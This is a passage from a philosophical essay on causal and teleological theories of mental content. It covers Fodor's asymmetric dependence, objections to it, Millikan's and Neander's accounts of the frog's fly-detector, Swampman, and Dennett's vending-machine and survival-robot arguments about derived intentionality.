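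The condition helps Fodor answer the charge of "pan-semanticism", that on a causal theory everything means something. Effects carry information about their causes throughout nature, and if that were enough for meaning, smoke would be a symbol. Fodor replies that meaning also requires a kind of robustness that not everything carrying information has. If only fires cause smoke, smoke has no wild tokens and fails the new condition. If a theatre's smoke machine also produces smoke, it would do so whether or not fires did, so smoke fails the condition on dependence.

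Causal chains are a harder case because they also involve asymmetric dependence. Lightning causes smoke by starting fires, so the link from lightning to smoke depends on the link from fire to smoke. The reverse does not hold, since arsonists would still produce smoke if lightning didn't. But smoke does not mean *fire* in the way that "horse" means *horse*, because all the smoke that lightning produces comes from a fire, whereas the woman tokened "horse" with no horse anywhere in the causal chain.

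Fodor thought that asymmetric dependence occurs outside perception. Lancaster University's course notes, *Fodor*, use his comparison of naming and paging. A hotel can summon John by calling "John" only because that is his name, but it would still be his name if hotels stopped paging people.

Fodor wanted only sufficient conditions for content, so something that fails them may get its content in some other way. This matters for thoughts about addition or negation, since abstract things like these cannot cause anything. For unicorns, Fodor relied on the fact that laws relate properties, so it can be a law that unicorns *would* cause "unicorn" even though there are none. Thoughts about Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once believed in, would need another account, because there are no laws about a single object.

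### Which link depends on which?

The field example gave a neat result because it broke the two links in different ways. Cummins noticed this in a parallel case with mice and shrews. A horse causes "horse" by looking like a horse, and a cow at dusk causes it in the same way. One can therefore break each link either between the animal and the look or between the look and "horse".

| Link broken | How | What happens to the other link |
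|---|---|---|
| Cows to "horse" | Cows no longer look horsy to her, because she has learned the difference | Horses still cause "horse" |
| Cows to "horse" | A horsy look no longer sets off "horse" | Horses stop causing "horse" too |
| Horses to "horse" | A horsy look no longer sets off "horse" | Cows stop causing "horse" too |
| Horses to "horse" | Horses no longer look horsy, because of a disfiguring disease | Cows at dusk still cause "horse" |

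Fodor gets his asymmetry only if cows stop triggering the symbol because they no longer look horsy, and horses stop triggering it because looking horsy no longer triggers it. If the links break in other ways, the dependence can be mutual, absent or even reversed. One could stipulate in the theory that the links break in the required ways, and Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against doing so. But he thinks the result would be "a technically defensible equivalence" and not an explanation of why the symbol means *horse*.

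Putnam makes a similar complaint in *A Theory of Reference*, about words rather than inner symbols. Pictures of cats cause people to say "cat". If they didn't, it might be because most people had no idea what cats look like. But then cats would not make them say "cat" either, so the dependence would be mutual. Putnam suggests that Fodor could reply that the law requires only that cats *sometimes* cause "cat". That law would still hold, since zoologists would presumably still recognise cats.

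Putnam thinks "soldier" is a harder case for Fodor's theory. Both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If the pretenders did not, the most likely reason would be that the word meant something else, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who can always spot an impostor. Putnam objects that such people would be very unlike us, and that their knowledge of who is a soldier would presuppose the ability to refer to soldiers.

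Fodor's general answer to arguments of this kind was that they mistake which truths are more basic. In a passage that Rønning quotes, he wrote that truths about lawful relations between properties are "deeper" than truths about what would happen to individuals. One can know that a law holds without knowing much about which counterfactuals it makes true. On this view, we can learn about the dependence by imagining that a link is broken, but the dependence does not consist in what would happen if it were broken.

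This is a fair answer to the complaint that the conditions need a complicated definition, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If the counterfactuals don't settle which law depends on which, it is not obvious what does, and Fodor's examples are persuasive mainly because the counterfactuals seem so clear.

### Electrodes, drugs and retinal images

Since Fodor's conditions are only sufficient, a critic can show either that they assign the wrong content or that hardly anything satisfies them. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued in 1994 that hardly anything does. A surgeon with a well-placed microelectrode could presumably activate the symbol "horse" in anybody's brain, whether or not horses had any effect on it. If the same is true of all inner symbols, every symbol has a cause that does not depend on the one that is supposed to give it its content, and the theory applies to nobody.

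Fodor could reply that the conditions, as worded, concern only things that *actually* cause the symbol, and few people have electrodes in their brains. But then a patient would apparently stop satisfying the conditions as soon as the surgeon switched on the current, and it is hard to believe that this could change what she means by "horse". A better reply would be to limit the competing causes to those that work through the senses and ordinary thought, but this limit is difficult to state without relying on the notion of a thought.

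Drugs are less of a threat to the theory because a dose of LSD may cause "horse" on one occasion and "teapot" on another, so there is probably no law linking the drug to "horse" in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence of Robert Rupert's "best test" theory, a rival causal theory.

In 1990 Fodor discussed the possibility that his theory assigns the wrong content to "horse". Light from a horse forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the symbol. If this were the only route, horses would cause "horse" only because horsy images do, but horsy images would still cause "horse" even if horses came to look different and stopped producing them. By all the theory's conditions on dependence, the symbol would then mean *horsy retinal image*.

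Fodor replied that there is more than one route from horses to thoughts of horses. People recognise horses from the front or the side, by their whinny or their smell, from hoofprints, or because somebody tells them. The link with horses therefore does not depend on any single kind of sensory pattern. The complete set of patterns is open-ended, and Fodor saw no reason to think that such a mixed collection could figure in a law.

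This seems to prevent the symbol from meaning a retinal image, but the encyclopedia notes a further problem. If horses changed their appearance, the old image would still set off the symbol. The conditions require the link between the image and the symbol to depend on the link between horses and the symbol, and it does not. No link is then fundamental, so the theory assigns the symbol no content. Fodor also cannot give this reply for any creature or device that has only one route to what it detects.

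### Jade, water and the very rich

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. For someone at that time, anything that stopped jadeite from causing the symbol "jade" would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Because the dependence is symmetric, the conditions do not allow the symbol to mean either mineral. According to the encyclopedia, they don't allow it to mean *jade* either, because breaking the link with either mineral would also break the link with jade.

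Aydede gives the most detailed account of Fodor's replies, using water and its imaginary double XYZ. Fodor could dismiss Putnam's Twin Earth by arguing that the laws of nature rule out XYZ, and that only possibilities consistent with those laws count. But this would not deal with jade, or with two different liquids on the same planet that nobody can tell apart. Aydede imagines two tribes living before modern chemistry, one with water and the other with XYZ, in parts of a wood that nobody can travel between. Each tribe would apply its symbol to both liquids.

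Fodor suggested in a footnote that the symbol means only the local liquid if the other is too far away to reach in a lifetime, but covers both if the other is just over the hill. Aydede points out the odd consequence that a taboo on using the only mountain pass, or the arrival of a spaceship, might change what the tribe was thinking about.

Fodor's other reply was that people have "a settled policy" of using "water" only for things of the same kind as the local stuff. In a world where they could tell the liquids apart, they would stop applying the word to XYZ. But policies are intentional, so Fodor had to restate this for inner symbols as a claim about what the symbols would track in such a world. Aydede objects that people who can tell the liquids apart have learned some chemistry and so have different dispositions from the tribe. The theory is meant to depend on the dispositions people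 have now.

He concludes that Fodor should accept that the tribe's symbol means *water or XYZ*, and that this may not be so bad. The result is quite natural for jade, because the ordinary word covers both minerals, but for water it conflicts with most philosophers' verdict on Twin Earth. Fodor later told Aydede that only some counterfactuals are relevant to a law, and that he did not think he had to give a criterion for picking them out.

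Putnam describes a word that refers to people who never cause anyone to say it. He imagines that somebody coins "superbillionaire" for a person with at least a hundred billion dollars. Five or six people qualify, but they hide the extent of their wealth, and neither they nor their friends and bankers use the word.

The natural reply is that this word has a definition and gets its meaning from the words in that definition. Putnam anticipates this reply. He argues that one must interpret a language before one can tell which of its words have definitions, whereas Fodor wanted to settle reference without interpreting anything first. But sufficient conditions can be applied without sorting the words in advance. If a symbol does not meet them, one looks for another source of its content. Putnam also assumes that Fodor must give necessary conditions, but Fodor needs only sufficient ones. Putnam's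 example shows that the theory leaves out many words, as Fodor would agree.

### Could anything but meaning explain the dependence?

Several critics, including William Seager and Adams and Aizawa, have argued that the dependence exists only because of what the symbol means. If "horse" is considered simply as a pattern of activity in the brain, many things ought to be able to set it off, and it is unclear why cows should be able to do so only because horses can. If the reason is that the pattern means *horse* and the woman took the cow for one, then Fodor's account is circular, because it uses the dependence to explain the meaning.

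Some mistakes have another explanation, which does not mention meaning. A cow at dusk sends roughly the same light to the eye as a horse does, so it triggers whatever a horse would. However, this explains only why the links from cows and horses to the symbol share a route, and it applies equally to both links. Once the woman can tell the animals apart, she could stop applying the symbol to cows and keep it for horses, or do the opposite. Keeping it for horses seems a much smaller change, but perhaps only because we already assume that she means *horse*. Saddles and questions about jockeys are harder still to explain, since they don't look like horses and seem to call up "horse" only because of what it means.

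Cummins quotes Fodor's reply to a similar worry. Physicists detect protons with instruments and a lot of theory, so the link between protons and "proton" relies on many other thoughts that have content. Fodor replied that his theory of content does not have to mention those thoughts. Only "the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation" matters, whatever maintains it, and one can state that condition without semantic terms.

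Cummins objects by imagining someone who explains temperature by the amount of "caloric" in a thing and, when asked what caloric is, says it is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This answer identifies caloric without explaining it. Likewise, one can identify the mechanism that connects protons with "proton" without using any semantic words. But if the mechanism works by drawing inferences from the physicist's beliefs, one must already understand representation to see how it works.

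This seems to be the most serious objection. Fodor is right that his conditions do not become circular just because thoughts help to bring them about. But his argument that aboutness is not basic requires non-intentional facts that *make* a symbol about horses. If the symbol has its pattern of dependence because it means *horse*, the pattern is a reliable sign of its meaning, not the source of it. To answer this, Fodor would have to show that the dependence of some symbols has a purely causal explanation, and that the other symbols can be built from these.

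### Where the theory stands

Fodor kept looking for such a starting point. *Minds with meanings* (2020) discusses a later book he wrote with the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who ran experiments on how people keep track of moving objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this tracking is a reflex that begins in early infancy and involves no concepts, not even the concept of an object. If they are right, tracking is a causal link between mind and world that does not depend on what anybody already thinks. That would be useful to Fodor, though it would leave much to explain about how a person comes to think that the tracked object is a horse.

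Few philosophers now believe that asymmetric dependence solves the disjunction problem. The encyclopedia reports no agreement on any solution, and says that attempts to separate the right causes from the wrong ones repeatedly risk presupposing meaning. The theory still has defenders. *Fodor’un Asimetrik Bağımlılık Teorisi*, an article in a Turkish journal, argues that Fodor may be able to overcome three challenges to it, including "wild causation". Papers by Peter Schulte in 2018 and by Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián in 2020 continue work on the retinal image problem, but they concern other causal theories.

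In the comments on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one of the Rutgers philosophers said that, for all they knew, Fodor still thought his account worked "just fine", but objected that no causal or biological theory picks out contents as precise as those of our thoughts. Wherever there is a cow, there are also undetached cow parts and a temporary stage in a cow's life, and anything that links a symbol to one of these links it to the others. This is worse than the problem of jade, because chemists eventually separated the two minerals, but nobody could ever separate a cow from its undetached parts. Another commenter thought that most of the recent progress had come from theories based on biological function, which Fodor had rejected.

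The conditions of Fodor's theory involve laws, causes and dependence, but not brains or makers. Fodor also insisted that what a symbol means depends on its dispositions and not on its history. He accepted that Swampman, an imaginary being who appears by chance as an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson, can think that it's Wednesday as soon as he exists. By the same reasoning, if an engineer builds a machine with an internal symbol that meets the conditions, they determine what the symbol means, whatever the engineer intended it to stand for.

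## A frog that snaps at pellets: content from biological function

Many philosophers who share Fodor's aim think that what a state means depends on its history and not only on its present dispositions. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood, although nobody designed it and it can no longer pump. If a state in an animal's brain is *for* signalling food in the same sense, then its occurring when there is no food would be an error, even if nobody had ever set a standard for it to meet. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic, from the Greek *telos* (purpose), and their usual test case is a frog.

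### What the frog's eye responds to

For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. They faced each frog's eye towards the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and used magnets behind the metal to move small objects across its field of view. They found four groups of fibres. Three respond respectively to sharp contrasts that stay in view, to moving edges and to dimming. The fibres in the fourth group, which they called convexity detectors, come closest to being insect detectors.

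A convexity detector fires when a small dark object enters its part of the visual field, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large object. In one test the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the detector fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, it did not fire.

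The frog's behaviour fits these findings. Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, and that it will leap at anything with the size and motion of an insect or worm, so even a bit of dangled meat fools it.

The word "fools" already implies that the frog got something wrong. In the philosophers' version of the case, somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog, which snaps at it. This looks like an error, because frogs snap to feed themselves and lead is not food. But the frog's eye and brain did just what they do when a fly goes past. The frog's inner state also correlates better with small dark moving things than with flies, so on a simple causal theory the frog was right about the pellet, which is the disjunction problem again. Fodor's own solution helps little here, since flies and pellets set off the state by the same route and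 the frog has no other way to recognise a fly.

### Functions with and without a designer

Function theorists say that whether the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet depends on what its inner state is for. They therefore need an account of function that does not mention anybody's purposes.

The usual account of biological function is historical. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the function that an item gets from its history its *proper function*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Karen Neander defined an organ's proper function roughly as doing whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Hearts make a thumping noise when they pump, but only the pumping helped, so pumping is their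 function.

On this account, an organ can have a function that it is unable to perform. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes nothing still has that function because the damage does not change what its predecessors did. If a gland's function were just one of the things it is now disposed to do, a gland that could no longer secrete melatonin would have lost the function and would not be failing at anything. The standard is also purely descriptive, because calling the gland defective compares it with its ancestors and does not imply that it has broken a rule.

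A trait's function can also change as a species evolves. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. Some theorists therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for.

Fred Dretske connected function with meaning differently, starting from natural meaning, which he called indication. By his definition, a state indicates a fly only if there is a fly and the state, given some background conditions, makes the fly's presence certain, so indication leaves no room for error. Feser (2010) explains the next step with a doorbell. When a faulty bell rings by itself, we still take the ring to mean that somebody is pressing the button, because the bell's function is to signal this. Dretske called this *functional meaning*, and unlike indication it can be false.

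People assigned the doorbell its function when they made and installed it. Dretske suggested that other functions are natural, most plausibly those that derive from an organism's biological needs. He also suggested that a mental state means what it has the natural function to indicate. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* gives the example of a state that is supposed to indicate that it is dark. The state's content is that it is dark, even when the state occurs at noon. Assigned functions also allow for error, since a doorbell can ring when nobody is at the door. Dretske therefore needs natural functions only to make the content original, which assigned functions can't do because they depend on what people intend.

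### Bacteria that swim the wrong way

Dretske looked for "nature's way of making a mistake" in a very simple organism. Some marine bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They carry tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down to sediment with little oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up and die, which seems to be such a mistake.

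He decided that it was not a clear case. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they were wrong. But one can equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection favoured them for indicating low oxygen *by* indicating the field's direction, so the history seems to support both descriptions. A second detector, such as a light sensor, would not help, because one could then say the function was to indicate magnetic north or reduced light.

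In 1986 Dretske answered that only a creature that can learn has states with definite content. Such a creature can keep acquiring new ways of detecting the same thing, so its state cannot have the function of indicating a fixed list of nearby signals. Fodor later used much the same idea to deny that "horse" means a retinal image.

This answer would deny content to inborn perception, presumably including the frog's. Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988, though he still thought only learning could produce the kind of content that explains behaviour. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that appealing to learning does not make misrepresentation possible in the way Dretske wanted. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also thinks Dretske failed to get representation by combining reliable correlation with function, but that some aspects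 of his failure point towards a better theory.

Dretske's appeal to learning also brings back Fodor's objection that nothing marks the end of a learning period. A child who calls a cow a horse may have made a mistake, or she may still be learning what the symbol will mean, and it is hard to see what could settle which.

A function theorist can answer this by treating learning as a kind of selection. Suppose a child keeps using an inner symbol because it has guided her successfully around horses. This selection doesn't have to stop at a particular point, just as natural selection continues to weed out harmful mutations long after a useful trait has spread to the whole population. The symbol's function depends on which successes actually kept it in use, so it doesn't matter that a cow at dusk *would* have set it off during the lessons. The success must be something like food or safety, because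 if it is a teacher's approval, the symbol's content again depends on the teacher's intentions.

### Food, or something small and dark?

Millikan's theory starts from how a signal is used. She holds that every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and that selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the other beavers, which dive for cover, are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as the frog's visual system and the mechanisms that shoot out its tongue.

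The content of the frog's signal depends on the function of its consumer, the tongue mechanism. That function is to get food, since this is how the mechanism helped earlier frogs to survive. When it succeeded in the past, there had to be food at that place and time for the success to be more than luck. The signal therefore means that there is food there, not specifically a fly, because an edible beetle would have fed the frog as well. A signal triggered by a pellet is an error because the pellet is not food.

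Signals in a more complex system can vary in several respects at once. Honey bee dances vary in the length and direction of one part, the waggle run, and the bees that follow a dance fly a matching distance and direction. Their flights succeed when nectar is at the corresponding place, so the dance means that nectar is there. Papineau likewise argues in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that the content of a monkey's alarm call depends on the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive.

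Millikan, unlike Dretske, does not require signals to be reliable. The course notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* mention very cautious warning signals, which animals often give when there is no danger. It is hard to see how such a signal could mean danger on Dretske's account. On Millikan's it can, as long as the signal coincided with danger often enough for the response to be beneficial.

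Critics reply that the frog's success depends on too many conditions. The frog needed oxygen and gravity, but a defender of Millikan can exclude these because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. It is harder to exclude the conditions that the fly carries no infection and that no hungry crow is nearby. Neander objected that the frog's signal would then mean something absurdly detailed. Millikan answered that the visual system cannot have the function of producing a signal with that content, because nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows.

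Paul Pietroski invented animals called kimu to show how strange Millikan's results can be. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climb keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, and no kimu ever represents anything as red. But if someone put a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk over to it.

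Millikan accepts this conclusion. She asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if a state could represent only the properties that cause it, since a tortoise can't see that something is nutritious. That is a fair question, but "I see red" seems to explain why a kimu walks towards the flag much better than "no snorf here" does.

Neander would agree about the kimu. Her theory starts from what a perceptual system can detect. Selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things, because these were often nutritious. But no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutrition as such, so selection could not have favoured that sensitivity. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. Neander argues that this is also the content scientists need to explain how a frog sees.

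She adds a condition to prevent the signal from meaning a pattern of light on the retina. The condition is that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. This resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, but the asymmetry is in the history of selection rather than in present laws.

On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet gets a bad meal but sees correctly, because the pellet really is small, dark and moving. Her view still allows for errors, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs.

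Nicholas Agar combines the two answers, so that the signal means small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez thinks the signal refers to the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, motion and nutrition so often go together, which would be something like flies. Most of the proposals differ on whether the signal is accurate when the frog sees a pellet or an edible beetle, both small, dark and moving. Millikan's and Agar's agree on both cases, and would differ only if the signal occurred in response to food that was not small, dark and moving.

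| Proposed content | Proposed by | Snapping at a lead pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is food there | Millikan | Error | Correct |
| Something small, dark and moving is there | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| There is small, dark, moving food there | Agar | Error | Correct |
| There is a fly there | Martínez | Error | Error |

### Flies and whatever looks like a fly

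Fodor thought this disagreement showed something wrong with the whole approach. He considered a case he knew was unrealistic, in which all the flies where frogs live are small dark moving things and all the small dark moving things there are flies. Snapping at flies would then help frogs exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things. We can describe the function either way, and content that depends on our choice of description is not part of nature.

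Fodor held that in "selection favoured snapping at flies", as in "she is sitting next to Jones", one can replace a term with any other that picks out the same things without affecting whether the sentence is true. Descriptions of beliefs and intentions do not allow such replacements, so selection seems unable to supply the kind of content they have. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor grants for argument's sake that frogs intend to catch flies, and notes that intentions differ by what they are intentions to do. Natural selection has no intentions to distinguish in this way. He eventually concluded that the theory of natural selection was itself flawed, and in 2010 he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini published a book against it.

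*Darwin and Disjunction* denies that the descriptions are interchangeable, because a trait counts as a solution to a selection problem under some descriptions but not others. It argues that foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food, could not make its generalisations if this were false.

The heart shows why this reply is right, though limited. Every heart that pumps also thumps, yet biologists don't think they can choose which of the two is its function. The animal survived because its heart pumped, and it would have survived even if the heart had made no sound. This distinction concerns what caused what, so no mind has to make it. In the same way, flies benefited the frog by being edible, and their belonging to the order of insects that zoologists call flies added no further benefit.

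But we cannot use a causal distinction to choose between two properties that both played a part. Neander illustrates this with antelopes in which selection favours a new form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin helps them take up more oxygen, so they can climb higher, find better pasture, stay healthier and have more young. Every step helped to spread the trait. Likewise, the frog's visual system responded to dark specks, which led the frog to catch edible things, which kept it alive. This difficulty arises even without Fodor's unrealistic assumption.

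Millikan and Neander each say which step matters, and each gets one definite answer. Their answers differ because Millikan wants to explain how the signal helped frogs to live, while Neander wants to explain how frogs see. I don't think the frog's history contains a further fact that would show one of them to be wrong. Fodor's argument therefore succeeds against the idea that "function" by itself picks out a single content. It doesn't show that there is no natural standard of error, because both standards rest on facts about frogs that hold whatever anybody says.

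The remaining indeterminacy may be harmless in a frog. Bergman argues that it resembles ordinary vagueness, and that there is good reason to think it does not spread to human beliefs. Kingsbury likewise says that indeterminacy would be a fault in a theory of states that belong to complex representational systems, but the frog's state does not belong to one. A person can notice that something is small, dark and moving and wonder whether it is food, so they must have separate ways of representing those features and food. Nothing the frog does suggests that it has both. If so, a theory of the frog's signal leaves most of human thought unexplained.

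### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson introduced Swampman, an accidental duplicate of himself, as a possible problem for his own theory of content, which also appealed to history, though not to functions. The case is at least as much of a problem for function theorists. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the historical account his eyes are not for seeing and his brain states are not about anything. Davidson's family would find Swampman's remarks witty and interesting, but he would mean nothing by them.

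Most people find this hard to believe. Neander answers that they are misled by habit. Outside thought experiments, anything as intricate as an eye results from selection or design, so we attribute a function to anything with that sort of order, even in an imaginary case where we have stipulated that there was no selection or design.

Millikan and Neander also compare the case with water. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H2O, but if water is H2O, such water could not exist. If content depends on history, we can likewise imagine a Swampman with beliefs, but it could not exist. Biology already has categories that depend on history, since resembling an animal is not enough to make something its offspring.

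This makes the theory consistent but gives little reason to accept the verdict. The verdict also changes over time if learning can confer functions, because Swampman would then presumably begin to acquire contents as experience shapes his habits. His words would become meaningful over days or weeks, with no change that his friends could detect.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, because he takes the theory to describe what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who concedes this can no longer claim to have reduced content to selection.

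Fodor asks only for sufficient conditions for content, but this does not rescue Papineau from the Swampman problem. If a history of selection is sufficient but Swampman gets his content in some other way, that content must come from his present state and surroundings. The real Davidson has all of that too, so his history would add nothing to his thoughts. A function theorist does better to accept the strange verdict that Swampman's states have no content than to give up the claim that history makes the difference.

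### Which versions philosophers now defend

Some philosophers have tried to explain functions without appealing to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Gualtiero Piccinini identifies functions with regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Nanay's view has met heavy criticism, and Justin Garson has argued that no theory of function is really free of history.

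The historical versions still have the most prominent defenders. Millikan restated her theory at length in 2017, and according to an abstract on PhilArchive she replied in 2022 to critics who doubt that proper functions explain the traits that have them. The critics emphasised that a trait's spread can change the environment, and so change the pressures that originally favoured it. Neander's fullest statement also dates from 2017, and Schulte has since revised her account of why perception represents distant objects, because he thinks it goes wrong for smell. Another objection is that animals judge distance by cues that are correlated with distance but not caused by it, so a theory that requires the content to cause the state seems unable to count distance as part of the content.

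Tyler Burge has objected that all such theories find representation in too many places. He thinks a theory that gives contents to a bacterium's states has gone wrong, because biologists can explain everything the bacterium does without treating those states as true or false. Marc Artiga accepts that very simple organisms represent things and argues that saying so is useful. Schulte instead holds that representation requires mechanisms that keep track of an object's size, shape or colour while the light reaching the eye changes. Burge himself thinks such mechanisms distinguish real perception. Schulte's seems the better response, since it excludes bacteria but still allows some creatures that learn nothing to represent things.

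None of these theories yet explains how people think about democracy or quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor did better than its neighbours by detecting them. Millikan answers that new items can get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus may display a pattern that no octopus has displayed before, and the pattern is still for camouflage, because selection favoured the mechanism that makes it. A learning mechanism might similarly produce a concept with a function that nothing had before. The idea is promising, but nobody has worked it out for a concept like *democracy*.

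Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is among the most influential of the newer ones. It applies to systems that bring about an outcome in response to more than one kind of input, using inner states that correlate with the world or share its structure. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light might. Usually, natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have helped to stabilise the outcome. Shea also accepts functions that come from design, so on his theory a machine's inner states can represent things even if the machine has never evolved or learned.

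## A vending machine and a survival robot: is human aboutness derived too?

The frog's visual system got its function from natural selection, while a vending machine's coin detector got its function from engineers. Many philosophers think this difference is crucial. On their view, an animal's states can be about food without anybody's help, while the detector's states are about coins only because people want them to be. Daniel Dennett disagreed in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), arguing that human thoughts derive their content much as the detector's states do.

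The essay grew out of a group discussion of a draft of *Psychosemantics*. Dennett suggested that the group start its discussion of error with a very simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disc) as a coin. By Dennett's account, Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because "John Searle is right about one thing; he's right about artifacts like that". Fodor said they have only derived intentionality. This surprised Dennett, who had argued with Searle about this for years and had assumed Fodor was on his side.

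### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett describes a coin detector in an American drinks machine. A US quarter puts the detector into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs also produce Q, and some genuine quarters don't. Anyone who knew enough about the mechanism could describe a kind of slug that would always produce Q, and it would then be as much a law that these slugs cause Q as that quarters do.

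People nevertheless say the machine is mistaken about slugs and right about quarters. Dennett thinks only the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users justify this. Without those intentions, nothing would make the device a detector of quarters rather than a detector of slugs, or of either.

Now suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 look different from US quarters, but a standard vending machine responds to both in the same way, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine works just as it did before, but it is now correct to accept a quarter-balboa and a mistake to accept a US quarter, which counts as a slug in Panama.

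Dennett asks what the state means the first time a quarter-balboa goes in. He agrees with Millikan that this depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it has correctly detected one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon notice how useful it is. Dennett also imagines a counter on the machine that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of American service. If the franchise holder chose the machine for its new job, it doesn't matter that nobody reset the counter.

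Dennett expected his opponents to accept all of this about a vending machine, but they disagree when he says the same about people. Suppose that Jones, who is used to horses, wakes up on a planet that instead has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. He looks out of the window and sees one. Fodor and Searle would hold that there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes that he sees a horse or correctly believes that he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, just as there is no hidden fact about the machine.

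The move to Panama shows that the content of a state can change while everything inside the machine stays the same, but that alone doesn't show that the content is derived. Tyler Burge, one of Dennett's targets, argues that the content of human thoughts also depends on the thinker's surroundings, but he doesn't conclude that it comes from somebody else's purposes. The detector's content is derived because its new surroundings affect that content only through its new owner's purposes.

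### Fodor's theory applied to the detector

Fodor dismissed the detector without testing whether it meets the three conditions of his own causal theory, which is easy to do.

The detector perhaps meets the first condition, a law that quarters cause Q, although it rejects some genuine quarters. It fails the second, which requires slugs to cause Q only because quarters do. Neither the link from quarters to Q nor the link from slugs to Q depends on the other. If the US Mint made quarters lighter, the machine would reject them but still accept the old slugs, and if slug makers switched to the wrong alloy, it would reject their slugs but still accept quarters. Damaging the mechanism could break both links at once, but that would not reveal an asymmetry either.

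Slugs work only because engineers once built a machine to accept quarters, but Fodor's third condition excludes this historical dependence because only present dependence counts. A defender might reply that there is a present dependence too, because the engineers would adjust the machine if quarters changed, and the old slugs would then stop working. But until the adjustment, slugs would work and the new quarters would not. This dependence would also exist only because of what the engineers wanted, so it would be a poor basis for calling the content original.

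A better candidate for what Q means is a disc of a certain weight, thickness, diameter and material. Quarters and slugs cause Q only because they are discs of that kind, and such discs would still cause it if the Mint changed the quarter. If Q means this, the machine makes no mistake when it accepts a slug, and moving it to Panama doesn't change what Q means. But if a short circuit can also cause Q, even this content fails Fodor's test, because the short circuit's causing Q doesn't depend on discs causing it.

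So Q does not mean *quarter* on Fodor's theory, which supports his remark that this content comes from us. But this is because the detector has only one simple way of detecting coins, not because people made it. A frog has much the same problem with flies. A machine that could recognise a quarter by its design, by the sound it makes on a counter or by asking the person who paid with it would be closer to a human recognising horses. Fodor's theory therefore gives him no reason to extend his remark about "artifacts like that" to artefacts in general.

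Dennett suspected that the theory does no better for people. He asked what makes an inner symbol mean *horse* and not *horse or other quadruped that looks like one*. He thought Fodor would have to say either that a thinker can just tell or that the answer depends on what the symbol is for, and Fodor wanted to avoid both.

### The robot and the sleeper

The detector is too simple to have much in common with a human being, so Dennett imagines a more capable artefact. Someone wants to experience the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to take an interest. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if somebody wanted to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

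The robot has to find fuel, notice danger and make its own plans, because its owner will not be awake to guide it. Other people may build similar robots, so it must compete for limited supplies and judge whether an alliance is worth the risk. It will set itself further goals, some of which may take a century to achieve, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. It must also monitor its own states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Dennett thinks it would probably do well in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

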